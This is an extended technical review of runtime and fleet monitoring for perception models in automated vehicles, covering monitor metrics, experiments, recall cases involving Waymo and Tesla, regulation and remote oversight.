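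Neither figure takes account of what an error would do to the vehicle. Failing to detect a pedestrian on the pavement is usually less dangerous than failing to detect one in the lane, but both count as one bad frame. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for the whole system:

- Safety gain is the safety of the system with the monitor minus its safety without the monitor.
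- Residual hazard is the safety the system would have with a perfect model minus its safety with the monitor.
- Availability cost is how well the system does its job without the monitor minus how well it does it with the monitor.

All three are averages over the ODD, weighted by how often each input occurs. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor, so their sum must be the same for every monitor if the model and data are the same. The safety gain can be negative, for instance if needless emergency stops on a motorway cause more danger than the monitor prevents.

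Engineers cannot calculate these values exactly, because that would require knowing how traffic develops after each output. The simplest approximation is to count labelled frames. Suppose a detector makes a dangerous error in 50 of 1,000 frames, and the monitor flags 40 of these and 95 of the other 950. The safety gain is then 4%, the residual hazard 1% and the availability cost 9.5%. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes a more direct method, in which researchers run the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor and count the dangerous events it prevents and its unnecessary interventions.

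### What the landing experiment found

Dario and colleagues used the frame-counting version. They trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed the box too inaccurately or reported a runway that was not there. All figures in the table are shares of the whole test set.

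| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors caught 48% of the errors and rejected 41% of all images. This is only slightly better than chance, since rejecting 41% of the images at random would on average catch 41% of the errors. The ODD and OOD monitors alone were also close to chance. The OMS monitor did better, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the images. The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, because it has to reject images from outside the approach cone even if the detector handles them well.

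The researchers then added artificial fog, blur, noise and brightness changes to the images. In the thickest fog, the detector was wrong on 29.3% of them. The OOD monitor caught almost all of these errors but rejected 95% of all the images. With medium defocus blur, it rejected every image, which reduced the residual hazard to zero but left no camera images to use. With medium "frosted" blur, however, it caught only 16% of the errors. The OMS monitor caught only 27% of the errors in thick fog, although it rejected far fewer good images.

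Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for corrupted images because such images are rare in practice. This argument is weaker for a car, which drives through fog and rain every winter. Dario and colleagues also conclude that the availability of the monitored system is still too low for safety-critical use.

### Rare errors produce mostly false alarms

Even a much better monitor has a problem, because dangerous errors are rare. Suppose a monitor checks 10 frames a second, the model makes a dangerous error in 1 frame out of 10,000, and the monitor catches 95% of these errors and wrongly flags 1% of good frames. In an hour it checks 36,000 frames:

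dangerous errors: 36,000 × 1/10,000 = 3.6

true alarms: 3.6 × 95% ≈ 3.4

false alarms: 35,996 × 1% ≈ 360

Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real, even though the monitor's results would look excellent in a research paper. The AUROC and the false-alarm rate do not show this because they do not depend on how rare the errors are. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 good frame in 10,500. The OMS monitor in the landing experiment flagged 8.3% of the images that the detector got right. At that rate, a car would have almost 3,000 false alarms an hour.

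One remedy is to react only to several alarms in a row. But successive frames are alike, so if low sun causes a false alarm in one frame, it will probably cause another in the next. Runs of false alarms are therefore more frequent than they would be if frames were independent. In that case, the probability of three in a row would be 1% × 1% × 1%, or one in a million, and the car would experience such a run about once in 28 hours.

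Suppose the chance of a false alarm is still 1% overall but rises to 80% in the frame after a false alarm. The 360 false alarms then come in about 72 runs with an average length of five frames. Of these runs, 64% last at least three frames, so the car still has about 46 false alarms an hour rather than one every 28 hours. Waiting for the third alarm also adds 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres.

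The same dependence makes real errors harder to catch. If the monitor fails to flag a missed pedestrian in one frame, it will often fail in the next frames too. Combining checks that fail for different reasons, such as an image check and a comparison with the lidar, is likely to help more than repeating one check.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a car with two monitors. A Function Monitor compares several perception models, and an Anomaly Monitor checks for scenes unlike the training data.

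The Function Monitor first calculates a Safe Zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. It ignores objects outside the zone, since comparing every distant car would produce many harmless mismatches. Inside the zone, it compares the class, distance and box dimensions of each object across the models. The permitted differences come from a hazard analysis of the vehicle. If one model deviates too far from the majority, the system excludes that model's output from the sensor fusion and records the sensor data.

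The Anomaly Monitor examines the raw camera images with autoencoders and related networks. If it finds something unfamiliar, the system is designed to switch from the neural networks to a simpler program without machine learning. This program groups nearby lidar points into clusters and fits shapes to them, such as a rectangle for a vehicle and a cylinder for a pedestrian. It would have difficulty with a person lying on the ground, whose shape does not match an upright cylinder.

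Aslam and colleagues tested both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. They mounted a box with research sensors on the roof and ran two open-source models, one on the front camera and one on the front lidar. They did not test Volkswagen's own perception software.

To test the Function Monitor, researchers stuck a picture of a car on a cardboard box and placed it in the ID.3's path. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the lidar model assigned no vehicle class to the few points it received. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. With only two models there is no majority, so the monitor could not determine which one was right. The test therefore did not show that the system can exclude a faulty model and keep driving. The models can also agree and both be wrong, for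 instance if neither detects a pedestrian.

In a test of the Anomaly Monitor, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The monitor flagged the posture as unfamiliar, and the car stopped and recorded the scene. The researchers then retrained the perception model with the recording and repeated the test. The retrained model recognised the person as a pedestrian and the monitor raised no alarm, so the ordinary planner was responsible for stopping the car. Because the second test used nearly the same scene as the retraining data, it does not show that the model would recognise a different person lying on a different road.

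Aslam and colleagues report only qualitative results, without a detection rate, number of false alarms or driving time. They examined each monitor separately and had not yet tested the switch to the program without machine learning, which is central to the design. They do show that both monitors can run on a real car and stop it in two staged situations. They plan a quantitative evaluation on public roads.

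### A monitor with readable rules

When an autoencoder or a Mahalanobis distance triggers an alarm, an engineer learns little about the cause. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor that learns the conditions in which a detector is unreliable and expresses them as human-readable rules.

The monitor takes eight values for each image: the weather, the type of road, the time of day, whether the image is blurred, whether its contrast is low, and numerical measures of brightness, clearness and contrast. A learning method sorts the images into groups with similar conditions, each represented by a typical example called a prototype. An image belongs to a group to a degree between 0 and 1, which is why the method is called fuzzy:

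membership = 1 / (1 + distance² / spread²)

The distance is how far the image's conditions are from the prototype, and the spread is how varied the group is. If the two are equal, for example, membership is 0.5. Each group has a rule of the form "if the conditions resemble this prototype, expect the detector to be reliable", or unreliable. The method learns from one image at a time, so engineers can continue its training when they retrain the detector or collect new data.

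Salvi and colleagues used driving images from BDD100K and a ready-made detector, YOLOv5x6. They trained their monitor on 6,127 images and tested it on other images from a set of 2,626. It found ten groups of conditions and rated the detector reliable in eight. The other two were dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights and certain images of city streets on overcast days. The researchers used these groups to write a readable operational design domain (ODD) that includes clear, partly cloudy, overcast and snowy weather on city streets and highways, but excludes the two unreliable groups. About 87% of the test images fell within this ODD.

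They then tested the monitor inside this ODD on one dangerous situation, a stopped car ahead that the detector misses. For comparison, they trained other standard classifiers on the same conditions and added a monitor that guesses at random. The table uses the measures of Guerin and colleagues.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% |
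| Naive Bayes | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39.1% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 39.6% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |

The fuzzy monitor rarely interfered with the detector, but it caught none of the roughly 11 dangerous misses in the test. Salvi and colleagues still conclude that it improves safety, and argue that little room for a safety gain remains once the ODD excludes the unreliable conditions. That is plausible for dangerous misses, since there were so few. But the detector missed at least one object in about 41% of the images inside the ODD, and the monitor flagged only about 4% of those images. The neural network caught most of the dangerous misses, but only because it raised an alarm on more than three-quarters of the images.

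The table is also inconsistent. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 0.38% to 0.57%. Either the monitors did not all process the same images or some entries are wrong. Another weakness is that the weather, road type and time of day came from the dataset's annotations. A car would have to recognise these conditions itself, and would sometimes get them wrong.

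The readable groups are more useful for analysing safety before release. Salvi and colleagues combined the error rates of the eight reliable groups into a miss rate of about 23%. They assumed that a car travelling at 40 km/h meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, or 80 times an hour, and that every miss leads to a crash. This gives about 18 crashes an hour, far too many for any real system. The second assumption is deliberately pessimistic. In their example, the tracker loses a car only after nine missed frames in a row, and a crash follows after another five. If misses were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be about 1 in 770 million. Misses are not independent, so the crash rate could lie anywhere between these extremes, and engineers would need to measure how long misses last to narrow the range.

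### What engineers say about monitors

Two interview studies describe the difficulties companies have had with monitors. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) draws on ten interviews with people in the automotive, telecommunications and related industries, including two academics with industrial experience. Five interviewees had difficulty defining suitable metrics and limits for a monitor. One asked how high a confidence score must be to ensure that a classification is correct. As the softmax example shows, this question has no general answer.

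Four interviewees could see only a model's inputs and outputs, in one case because the supplier kept the details secret. A carmaker with such limited access can still monitor the model using image statistics, the fuzzy rules or comparisons between sensors. It cannot use Mahalanobis distances or the boxes in the landing experiment, which need the network's internal values, so it has to do without the type of monitor that did best on ordinary images in that experiment.

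The interviewee with the secretive supplier said that monitors must use very little memory and computing power, and might even need a separate device. The interviewee also warned that monitors reject some correct detections. For example, if a model finds 98 of 100 pedestrians and the monitor rejects 3% of those detections, about 95 remain. Whether this makes the car less safe depends on how it responds to the monitor's alarm. Deleting the detection could cause a collision, while treating it as uncertain and slowing down would mainly delay the trip.

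These remarks about suppliers, computing power and lost detections all come from one developer and test engineer for automated driving, so they do not show how common the problems are. The 2025 and 2026 results do support the concern about lost availability. They also suggest some progress on metrics, since both Salvi and Dario used the measures that Guerin and colleagues proposed. Neither experiment measured the computing load in a car.

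Another interviewee objected to companies moving responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor. The study recommends dividing the safety requirements between the two, which could allow a simpler and faster monitor. The company would also have to set requirements for the model's training data, and the interviewees found these just as hard to specify.

Practitioners told Habibullah and colleagues, for a 2024 study, that detecting an exit from the ODD is difficult. Engineers have to specify what the car should detect and how accurately. "No heavy rain" is a clear rule for a driver, but a monitor needs a measurable quantity, a limit and a permitted error. The function will switch off in a shower if the limit is too strict and stay on in a storm if it is too loose.

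Later experiments have not removed this difficulty. The landing monitor checked only one of its four ODD conditions, and the fuzzy-rule study assumed that a separate monitor would detect when the car leaves the ODD.

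## Finding failures across a fleet

Fleet monitoring means collecting and analysing data from many vehicles in use to find model failures and trends. A runtime monitor checks only one car's perception from moment to moment. If that car brakes for nothing under a bridge, the monitor cannot distinguish a freak reflection from a weakness in the model, but if 200 cars do the same under that bridge, the model is probably at fault.

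### From a trigger to a decision

A car records far more data than it can send. Suppose it has eight cameras, each producing 5 megabits of compressed video a second. A 20-second clip from all eight is 100 megabytes, so 100,000 cars uploading one clip a day would send 10 terabytes daily. The car therefore keeps only the most recent recording in memory, overwrites it continually and saves a clip when a trigger fires. A trigger is a rule that engineers write in advance.

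| Trigger | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The driver brakes hard or swerves | An object the system did not report | Errors that needed no evasive action |
| The driver takes over from the function | Behaviour the driver did not trust | Errors the driver did not notice |
| Two models or sensors disagree | An error in at least one of them | Errors they share |
| A track begins or ends close to the car | An object detected late or lost | Objects the model never detects |
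| A runtime monitor raises an alarm | Unfamiliar or degraded images | Errors on ordinary images |

The car uploads the clip with the model's output, the software version and the state of the sensors. Privacy law limits what the company may collect and how long it may keep it.

Most clips show harmless events, such as a driver braking hard for a yellow light, and one plastic bag on a busy road can trigger recordings in hundreds of cars. Software groups similar clips, removes duplicates and ranks the rest, usually by how close the car came to a collision. If annotators can review 1,000 clips a day out of 100,000, they see only the 1% that the software ranks highest.

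**Labelling.** Annotators draw the correct boxes so that a program can count what the model missed. They also describe the event, for example "low sun" or "function engaged". Engineers need these descriptions to find similar events later, and inconsistent descriptions make the search unreliable.

To find which part caused a failure, engineers rerun the software on the recording and replace one part's output with the annotators' version. If the planner makes the right decision once it receives a correct object list, the error came from perception or tracking. If it still makes the wrong one, the engineers look at the predicted movements of other road users or at the planning rules.

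The company decides how to respond based on how often the failure occurs and how severe the harm could be. It can fix the failure in the next release, send an urgent correction, narrow the operational design domain or declare a safety defect. In the United States, declaring a safety defect leads to a recall, even if the company repairs every vehicle with an over-the-air update.

Little published research describes how well carmakers run this loop. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) covers machine learning in general. It surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, 77% of whom monitored their systems in use. When asked how, 47% named automated monitoring, 19% manual checks and 9% user feedback. *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 188 practitioners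 in 2022 and found that many models in use had no monitoring.

In the 2025 survey, 60% of participants needed two days or less to find and correct a problem, and 12% needed more than a week. Some complained that false alarms wore them out and that alert thresholds were hard to set. About three-quarters of those who monitored had encountered problems in use, compared with about half of those who did not. This may be because monitoring reveals problems, or because teams start monitoring after a bad experience.

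The survey is not specific to vehicles. Its participants most often had experience in education, engineering or healthcare, and two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer. They most often ran models on cloud services, where a team can inspect every input and replace the model within minutes. A carmaker has to retrieve recordings from cars, annotate them and test a safety-relevant change before releasing it, so two days would be very fast.

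### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a car runs a model without letting its output control the vehicle. The released model works as usual while a candidate for the next release processes the same images, and the car saves a clip when the two disagree. A carmaker can also run a whole function this way, such as emergency braking. If the function requests full braking and the driver carries on without incident, the request was probably a false positive.

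Running a candidate model in a vehicle without giving it control tests the model in real traffic, and its errors put no one at risk. The method is less useful for testing planning, because the candidate's decisions don't affect the surrounding traffic. If the candidate had braked two seconds earlier, the cars behind would have reacted, changing the rest of the scene.

Shadow mode is better for comparing two models than for measuring either one. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pedestrians, the released model misses 50 and the candidate misses 30, with 20 missed by both. The candidate then finds 30 that the released model misses, and the released model finds 10 that the candidate misses. By labelling these 40 disagreements, engineers can learn that the candidate misses 20 fewer people, but they cannot calculate either model's recall because they do not know about the 20 people both models missed.

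Statisticians have a method for estimating such a hidden number, which biologists use to count animals. If the two models erred independently, the number missed by both would be about

(30 × 10) / 940 ≈ 0.3

where 940 is the number of pedestrians both models found. The true number in this example is 20, more than 60 times as many. Two models trained on mostly the same images tend to miss the same people, and the estimate is then far too low.

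### Failures that no trigger catches

Suppose a man in a dark coat stands beside an unlit road. The camera model misses him, the lidar returns too few points from him to form an object, and the radar cannot separate him from the guard rail. He waits and the car drives past. The car saves no data from the encounter, because nobody brakes, no object track ends and no two sensors disagree.

More triggers of the same kind will not find him. One alternative is to upload and label randomly chosen clips, but this is slow. If 1 frame in 100,000 contains such a miss, annotators have to label about 300,000 frames for a 95% chance of finding one. They may also overlook the man if he is barely visible.

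Another method works backwards from a detection. If the model detects a pedestrian at 10 metres, software can trace him back through the recording and establish that he was already there at 35 metres. This reveals late detections with little effort, but only for objects that are detected at least once.

The remaining evidence comes from sources outside the car, such as police reports, insurance claims, complaints and other people's cameras. It arrives late and covers only events that somebody noticed, but it does not depend on the sensors and models that may have failed. It played a large part in both main cases below.

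### Safety performance indicators

A company has to decide what to count before it can notice a trend. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity with a limit, tied to a claim in the argument that the vehicle is safe. The term comes from the American standard UL 4600, which, according to Pavlitska and colleagues, explicitly addresses the difficulties of neural networks.

For example, a company might claim that its cars stay stopped for a school bus with flashing lights. The indicator could be the number of times a car moves off too early per 10,000 encounters with such a bus. If the number exceeds the limit, the claim is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. Such indicators give earlier warning than crash counts because these events are much more common than crashes.

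An indicator's denominator matters as much as its count. If the school-bus indicator were measured per kilometre, it would improve every summer when the buses stop running, even if perception had not. Perception indicators need a breakdown by weather and light for the same reason.

### How many kilometres it takes

If events occur independently and at a constant rate r per kilometre, the probability of no event in N kilometres is

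P(0) = exp(−r × N)

The highest rate still compatible with seeing none, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

r = −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

After 30 million kilometres without an event, the true rate could still be 1 per 10 million kilometres. To show that the rate is below 1 per 100 million, a fleet needs 300 million kilometres without an event. A robotaxi fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 200 km a day would take 500 days to cover that distance. If the company installs new software every two months, no version comes close to 300 million kilometres, and the company has to argue that kilometres driven with older versions still count.

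For more frequent events, the problem is telling a real increase from chance. If the normal rate is 1 per million kilometres, 10 million kilometres bring 10 events on average, but 7 or 13 would be unremarkable. Suppose the company investigates whenever it counts 16 or more events in a period of 10 million kilometres. It would then investigate about 5% of periods at the normal rate, 43% if the rate had risen by half, and about 84% if it had doubled. Lowering the limit to 14 would catch 93% of doublings but cause false alarms in about 14% of periods at the normal rate.

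The robotaxi fleet drives 10 million kilometres in 17 days. Half a million private cars that average 30 km a day drive that distance in less than one day. If their manufacturer first sends an update to 1% of them as a precaution, those cars take 67 days to drive the same distance.

Real alarms are less reliable than these figures for two reasons. A company that tracks 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm per period. Events also cluster. If ten cars fail at the same roadworks in one afternoon, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, so engineers should count locations as well as events.

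Incomplete recording weakens the alarm further. If the triggers catch only half of all events, the company expects to record 5 instead of 10. An alarm set at 10 or more recorded events would then have a false alarm rate of about 3%, but would detect a doubled event rate only 54% of the time.

### Waymo and the school buses

In late 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles because they could drive past stopped school buses. Waymo described the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. The cars had slowed or stopped for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then moved off while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still extended.

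The cause was an interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo's cars already had a long-standing feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. With this method, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus and needing to move on. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the change.

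| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new software, which reaches most cars in mid-September |
| 22 September | Field monitoring picks up the first known case |
| October | Engineers investigate a rising rate of such events and find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on an urgent software change |
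| 5–17 November | The change reaches all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

The report attributes the problem to prediction and planning. A car that stops for a bus has usually detected it, so training a detector on more pictures of school buses would not have fixed the problem. However, the boundary between perception and prediction is partly a matter of definition. Fernández Llorca et al. (2025), in a review of how to test automated vehicles, count predicting other road users' behaviour as part of perception.

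Waymo's monitoring worked in that engineers noticed a rising rate and found its cause. Fifty-six days passed between the first known case and the update of the last car. During that time, Waymo's cars received 12 citations that the company links to the fault. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports, rather than information from Waymo, as the reason for opening the investigation.

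Violations continued after the change. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the Austin school district had documented 23 by late January, using cameras mounted on its buses. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Blad does not date them individually, but any before the August release would need a different explanation.

A later case had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five ordinary passenger cars also passed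 the stopped bus. Nobody was hurt. The report does not yet name a probable cause.

The car moved off because a person gave it a wrong answer, so the software change could not have prevented this error. An indicator that counts every illegally passed bus would include the event, but one limited to the original software fault would not. The question also suggests that the car's software had not determined whether the signals were active, so perception may have contributed.

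In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a remedy worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished the update. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the regulator also wants to know what caused the later incidents.

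Waymo answered that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays. Waymo has spoken of thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If there had been 2,000 a week over 20 school weeks without a violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be 3 in 40,000, or about 1 in 13,000 encounters. The true rate could be higher, because a violation can lead to a citation only if a camera or police officer records it.

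### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

The second case concerns perception directly. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a camera-only driver assistance system that the driver has to supervise. In October 2024, after four crash reports, NHTSA opened the investigation *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

When Tesla started to remove radar from its cars in 2021, it introduced a runtime monitor meant to detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation in March, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. It names sun glare and airborne obscurants such as dust as the conditions. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the monitor either failed to detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before the impact. In each of the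 additional crashes revealed in Tesla's answers to the agency, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024, seven months later, and began work on an improved monitor the next day. NHTSA does not explain the delay. By Tesla's own analysis, the improved version might have affected three of the nine crashes, but the company did not claim that it would have prevented them.

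Tesla also told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The count of nine is therefore a minimum. No one has published how many kilometres the cars drove in glare or dust, so nobody can calculate a crash rate or judge whether the update lowered it.

A car with only cameras also has fewer triggers for saving a clip, because it can't check the camera's detections against radar. The outputs of two camera models can still differ, but the same glare affects both, so they may make the same mistake.

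On the day it closed the first stage, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis under the same title, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. It added six recent incidents and still did not know when Tesla had sent out the improved monitor or which cars had it. The agency is also concerned about the updated monitor. In July it sent Tesla 24 requests for information, according to 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item that relays a report from the electric-car site Electrek. One is for material related to an internal document whose title translates as "radar saves us". Another concerns a 2024 change that turned the visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. The investigation has not yet led to a recall.

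### Other cases from 2026

Waymo filed two further recalls in 2026 and responded to both first by restricting where its cars drive. In one, according to NHTSA, a car could slow down for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it. By 20 April Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, but was still developing a final remedy. The slowing suggests that the car had detected something, but NHTSA does not say in its summary whether the car recognised the water as a flood.

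Waymo's cars could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving and, according to NHTSA, plans an update that will detect when a car is in such a zone and prevent cars from entering one. The need for better detection suggests a weakness in perception as well as in planning. Restricting the operational design domain (ODD) takes effect quickly and can be done without a diagnosis of the fault, but the car still cannot handle the same situation if it occurs elsewhere.

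On 23 January a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo wrote in a statement on its website, which Blad quotes, that the car had detected the child at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. If so, perception worked. NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have been driving more slowly near a school at drop-off time.

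NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) also concerns speed near schools. A petitioner alleges that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast there and supplied links to three videos. In October the agency began to consider whether to investigate, so the claim is still an allegation. A car that misreads or overlooks a temporary speed limit would not set off any of the usual triggers, because nobody has to brake.

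### What manufacturers have to report

In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes in which a level 2 system or an automated driving system was active within the 30 seconds before impact. Since an amendment in June 2025, companies must report the most serious crashes within five days. They report less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly. After the Santa Monica collision, Waymo informed NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later.

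The order covers crashes, not near misses or traffic violations, so a company does not have to report a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. This explains why crash reports prompted the Tesla investigation while media reports prompted the one into Waymo. A separate rule requires a company to file a recall once it determines that a safety defect exists.

Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three deaths in which a Tesla system was reportedly active and point out that redactions in the crash reports limit what the public can learn. A system can be active without having caused the crash, and outsiders would need the withheld details to judge whether it did.

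Most other large car markets, including the European Union, require approval before sale, and many use United Nations vehicle regulations. Regulation 157, for level 3 lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents in the field and report critical ones to the authority that approved the vehicle. Regulation 171, for level 2 driver assistance, requires them to monitor safety-critical events and report on the system's operation at least once a year. These duties are broader than the American order because they can include failures that did not end in a crash.

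In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a more general regulation for automated driving systems, which includes its own duties to monitor vehicles in service. The working party's parent body was due to vote on the regulation in June. UN vehicle regulations take about six months to enter into force after adoption, so this one could bind manufacturers in early 2027 at the earliest.

In the EU, Regulation 2018/858 governs vehicle approval and Regulation 2019/2144 adds safety requirements. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles and requires manufacturers to report on the vehicles' safety in service. Manufacturers must also satisfy the approval authority that they can manage safety throughout a vehicle's life, including when they change its software.

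The EU's AI Act applies to vehicles only indirectly. When the European Commission adopts new technical acts under the two vehicle regulations, it must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Fernández Llorca et al. list these requirements as risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act's articles on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents are not among them and do not apply to vehicles directly, so a carmaker's reporting duties for a perception model come from vehicle law.

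It is also unclear which parts of a car the requirements will cover. They apply to AI used as a "safety component", which the Act defines as a part that performs a safety function or endangers people if it fails. A pedestrian detector easily fits this definition. In EU law on machinery and lifts, however, a safety component is typically an extra part that the product could run without, such as an emergency stop. Fernández Llorca et al. object that this older meaning does not suit cars, because almost every safety-relevant part of an automated vehicle is also needed for driving. They ask lawmakers to specify which AI systems count.

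None of these laws prescribes which indicators a company should track for a perception model or how many labelled frames it needs. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, comes closer. Pavlitska and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive guidance on machine-learning risks among the standards they compared. Under its chapter on operation, developers should plan the monitoring before release, collect data from the field and check whether the assumptions in their safety argument still hold. If an assumption fails or the model changes, they have to assess the argument again.

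For a pedestrian detector, one such assumption could be that rainy nights make up 5% of driving. A carmaker that follows the specification, which is voluntary, would measure this share across its fleet and label a sample of rainy-night clips to measure the detector's error rate. It would revise its safety argument if either figure had changed.

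## How much a model may decide and change by itself

A carmaker that finds its perception model misses more pedestrians on rainy nights can give the model less authority in the rain, or it can change the model. Both options concern model autonomy, which covers how far the model's output takes effect without an independent check and how far the model may change itself in use.

### Who or what can overrule perception

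The table lists the main checks on a perception model. A vehicle can have several of them.

| Check | Level | Typical time to act | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver | 2 | A second or two | Hazards that appear while the driver looks away |
| User called back to the wheel | 3 | Several seconds | Errors that trigger no request to take over |
| Independent braking function | 2, 3 and 4 | A fraction of a second | Objects that its own sensors miss |
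| Remote staff | Mainly 4 | Seconds to minutes | Problems the car does not report |
| Controlled stop | 3 and 4 | Several seconds or more | Errors that no monitor detects |

The driver of a level 2 car can correct both kinds of error, by braking for a pedestrian the system missed or by pressing the accelerator when the car brakes for a shadow. The driver can do this only while watching the road. At 130 km/h, the car travels 72 metres during a two-second glance at a phone.

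A better model can also lead drivers to trust it more and catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 km and the driver catches 99% of them. One error then goes uncorrected every 100,000 km. If an improved system errs only every 10,000 km but the driver catches only 90%, one error still goes uncorrected every 100,000 km. A warning helps only if it comes in time, which it did not in Tesla's crashes in glare and dust.

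At level 3, the user may look away until the system alerts them to take over. They must then notice the alert, put down anything they are holding, look at the road, take the wheel and understand the situation. How long this takes depends on what they were doing, how urgent the situation is and how the car alerts them. A person can have both hands on the wheel before realising that the lane ahead is closed. If the system gives ten seconds' notice at 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres using perception that the system has just found doubtful. The car therefore needs some perception that stays reliable for those seconds.

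Automatic emergency braking can check the main system at every level if it has its own sensor and software. A radar-based function may brake for a stationary car that the camera model missed. If both functions use the same object list, emergency braking cannot help when a pedestrian is missing from that list. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) include redundant sensors and automatic emergency braking among the measures against limits in a function's performance.

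Normally, an independent braking function can add braking that the planner did not request, but it cannot cancel a needless stop. Engineers could let it cancel stops, but then a single faulty sensor could suppress a correct emergency stop.

### Help from a control room

A level 4 car may have nobody on board who can drive, so its operator employs staff in a control room. In remote assistance, a person answers a question or suggests a route and the car keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes through a data link. A delay of 0.3 seconds in the link adds 4.2 metres to the stopping distance at 50 km/h, so remote driving is better suited to moving a stranded car slowly than to avoiding a pedestrian.

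The two-monitor design by Aslam and colleagues includes such a control room. If the car cannot resolve a problem, responsibility passes to an operator who sees the camera images and lidar points. The operator can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive the car remotely or send someone to it. Responsibility returns to the car only after the operator confirms that the problem is over.

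Remote staff can overrule correct perception as well as faulty perception. In Austin, for example, they gave a Waymo car a wrong answer about a school bus. They can also be busy. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, gives the staffing rules of several cities. Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles set a default of one remote safety officer per car, but with approval one officer may supervise up to three. Staff must be on their way to a stuck driverless car within 15 minutes. Jiangmen requires at least one officer for every three cars.

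Suppose each of three cars needs help for two minutes in every hour, at independent times. When one car calls, the chance that at least one of the other two needs help at that moment is

1 − (29/30)² ≈ 7%

In a thunderstorm, all three may call at once. The car therefore has to be able to stop safely while it waits.

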